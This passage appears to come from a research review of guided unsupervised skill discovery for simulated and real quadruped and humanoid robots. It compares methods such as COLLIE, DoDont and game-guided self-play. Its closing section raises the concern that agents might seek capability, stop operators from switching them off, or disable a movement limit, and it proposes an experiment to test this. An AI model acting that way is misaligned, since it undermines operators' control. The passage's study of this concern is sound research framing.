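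Luan and colleagues also measured how individual skills performed on Ant tasks with penalties for unsafe areas. On the task of keeping to the north, the average skill scored 1,054 with COLLIE and −1,897 with METRA, while the best skills scored 1,460 and 1,249. Guidance therefore improved the typical skill far more than the best one, which matters more to a user who runs skills without testing them than to an agent that can search for its best skill. Staying within a range remained difficult for COLLIE, whose average skill scored −913, evidently because many of its skills still left the permitted area.

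A programmed rule supplied the labels in these experiments and also determined which squares counted as safe. With 10 labels instead of 40, coverage on the first test fell to 801 and varied widely between seeds.

### Labels for kinds of behaviour

Good and bad labels don't tell an agent to learn several different kinds of good behaviour. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore have the labeller name what a segment shows, such as running or flipping, or mark it as irrelevant. A classifier learns these labels, and part of each skill vector specifies the kind of behaviour that the skill should produce. The agent's reward is the sum of an entropy reward, a reward for distinct skills, and

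w log p(kind assigned to z | s, a),

where p is the classifier's estimate and w grows from 0 to 1 as the labels come in. A skill assigned to running earns more when its movements look like running to the classifier.

The labelling also gives a rough measure of how much unguided practice is irrelevant. A segment counted as relevant if it showed one of the later tasks, of which each body had four. When Hussonnois and colleagues drew segments at random, only about 15% of those from Quadruped and 2% of those from Hopper were relevant. These segments come from training, including its clumsy early stages, so the percentages don't describe the finished skills. For labelling, their method mainly selects segments that the classifier already rates as relevant, which raised the relevant share above half on all four bodies.

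After fine-tuning, their agents were more likely than not to beat each competing method on a randomly chosen task. Part of the gain comes from an easier search, because the agent tries only skills assigned to a relevant kind of behaviour. The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels. With 40 labels, the agents' skills before fine-tuning still did better than those of ComSD, which uses no human guidance.

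The authors tested human labelling themselves, giving 400 labels in about 20 minutes to an agent moving around a flat circular room. They disagreed with the simulated labeller 30% of the time, but the resulting skills looked much the same. It is still unknown whether this would hold for labellers who don't know the method, or for the movements of a robot with many joints.

### Rules of a game

In a competitive game, the designer specifies how to win but not which behaviours to use. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to play against earlier copies of themselves. Ants wrestled and fenced, robot arms played air hockey, and humanoids boxed. Every ten steps, a controller chose one of five or six skills, and it was rewarded only by the game. The skill policy received the game reward plus a reward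 for making its skills recognisable, as in DIAYN. It could not see the opponent, which favoured skills that kept the same meaning across situations.

Rho and colleagues argue that mutual information mainly determines "which behavior should belong to which latent code", and that something else, which in their method is the game, has to make the behaviours worth learning.

To compare skills, they had a language model describe a video of each one, then measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning. The differences were about twice as large as with the best of DIAYN, DADS and METRA on the Ant and the humanoid, and 28% larger on the arm. This measure suits their aim of letting people control a robot with a few buttons, but it gives higher scores to differences that people have words for. Five METRA skills for walking in different directions would probably get similar descriptions, although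 a robot might need all five.

The skills were also useful outside the games. Five people, two of them authors, steered the Ant and the humanoid through mazes and used the Ant to push a cube. They succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task, and the robots had no further training.

Judging skills one at a time can be misleading, as the air-hockey results show. Each skill moves the arm to one part of the table and holds it there, much like a DIAYN pose, but the arm hits the puck by switching between skills. The controllers used several skills in every game, but they also earned a bonus for varying their choices, so this doesn't prove that every skill was necessary. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot learn skills beyond what the game demands. A boxing humanoid, for example, is unlikely to learn to handle small objects.

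### What real quadrupeds needed

Skills for real robots must meet requirements that most simulated experiments leave out. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained 100 skills in simulation for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They rewarded distinct skills and penalised bouncing, rocking, high torque, rapid joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action and collisions. They also varied friction, mass, motor strength and delays during training, and gave the robot random pushes, so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real robot.

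These penalties did not prevent useless skills. When a single discriminator received the full description of the robot's motion, the reward rose fastest, but most skills were stationary poses. Cui and colleagues replaced it with three discriminators, one each for the body's velocity, tilt and joints, so a skill had to be recognisable in all three respects to earn the full reward. Coverage of velocities and tilts rose from 22.2% to 58.7%, while the best single discriminator, which received only velocity and tilt, reached 49.6%. The skills also ran on a real A1, but Cui and colleagues give no failure rate.

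*Divide, Discover, Deploy* warns that too much restraint can also be a problem, because rewarding smooth, attractive movement equally in every skill can limit diversity. Its method instead gives the reward for a stable stance a separate, adjustable weight, which the policy receives as an input. An operator can raise the weight when the robot should be cautious and lower it when the robot should move. Penalties on torque and joint speed still apply to every skill. The method also divides the state into parts and assigns a reward to each, such as METRA's for position and DIAYN's for orientation. Skills learned this way in simulation worked on a real quadruped without further training, and an operator could combine them, for example to duck while turning.

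In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained an A1 robot on the floor for five hours, without a simulator. Their method rewards forward speed while requiring the robot to produce many different postures and gaits. The designers define a set of safe states, in which the robot is upright. A separate network learns to predict departures from this set, and training discourages them. A person still had to bring the robot back whenever it left the training area.

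The resulting repertoire included many skills that hardly moved the robot, but its variety was useful when the robot was damaged. In three of five damage tests on the real robot, searching the repertoire for a gait that still worked gave better results than DayDreamer, which learns a single way of walking. In one case, the robot recovered within eight trials. A healthy robot doesn't need a gait that spares one leg, but that gait may be the best one available after the leg fails. The real-world comparison used only two runs per method.

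*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) combines a skill reward with task rewards, which moves it further from task-free learning. After 5,000 additional training steps with sensor noise and varied physics, an A1 robot leapt over a 46-centimetre gap, climbed a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under an obstacle 27 centimetres high.

### What guidance costs

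Guidance doesn't always reduce coverage. DoDont's Quadruped covered more ground than METRA's because running took it further than rolling. COLLIE's safe coverage combines gains and losses in one number, so it doesn't show how much total ground the agent lost. Cui and colleagues compare only agents trained with the same penalties, so their results don't show what agents lose by being penalised.

Grillotti and colleagues compared breadth and quality more directly by testing their varied repertoire in simulation against eight skills that all had to be nearly as fast as the best one. The varied repertoire did better when an upper-leg joint failed, but the eight fast skills did better when whole legs failed. Greater variety therefore did not always prepare the robot better for damage, even though variety seems useful for that.

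A guided agent may also lose skills that turn out to be important. If the undesirable videos show rolling, a robot may never learn to roll from its back onto its feet, which it needs to do after a fall. The main tests of DoDont, COLLIE and the method of Hussonnois and colleagues mostly score behaviour that the guidance favoured, so they would probably miss such a loss. Irrelevant practice can also lead to useful skills, as when Forestier and colleagues' robot found the useful joystick while reaching for the useless one. Hussonnois and colleagues reduce the risk of losing important skills by letting the agent explore freely before the labels take effect.

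### Whether this is still unsupervised

Grillotti and colleagues' reward for forward speed and Rho and colleagues' game rewards are task rewards, so pretraining with them is not unsupervised. Videos of running are close to a task reward when the test is how well the agent runs, and so are labels derived from the later tasks. COLLIE's labels are less like a task reward when they only rule out certain areas, because the agent still has to find its own behaviours in the remaining areas. Cui and colleagues' penalties do not specify a task, but they express a designer's view of how a robot should move.

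Kim and colleagues doubt that purely unsupervised learning is the right aim for real robots, and argue for adding a small amount of easily obtained supervision. This is reasonable for someone who has to protect an expensive machine. But when a guided agent beats METRA, this mainly shows that the extra information was useful. To judge the method itself, researchers need to give its competitors the same information, as Luan and colleagues did with DoDont.

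### Unsafe movement and the wider concern

The unwanted behaviour in these experiments is physical. Robots roll, flip, enter forbidden areas or hold useless poses, and guidance often reduces this. None of the experiments tests the wider concern that agents might seek capability for its own sake. The agents control robot bodies in simulators or small training areas, where they have no opportunity to gain resources or stop someone from switching them off. They also usually stop earning reward for new skills once they are given a task.

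A relevant experiment would need an agent that continues to set its own goals and can increase its future options against its operator's wishes, such as by disabling a limit on its movements. Researchers could then label a few of these actions as bad and check whether the agent also avoids unlabelled ones. COLLIE's success with hazardous areas is weak evidence about the outcome, because its labels spread to states a few steps away. That works when hazardous states lie close together, but two ways of getting around a restriction may share only their purpose.
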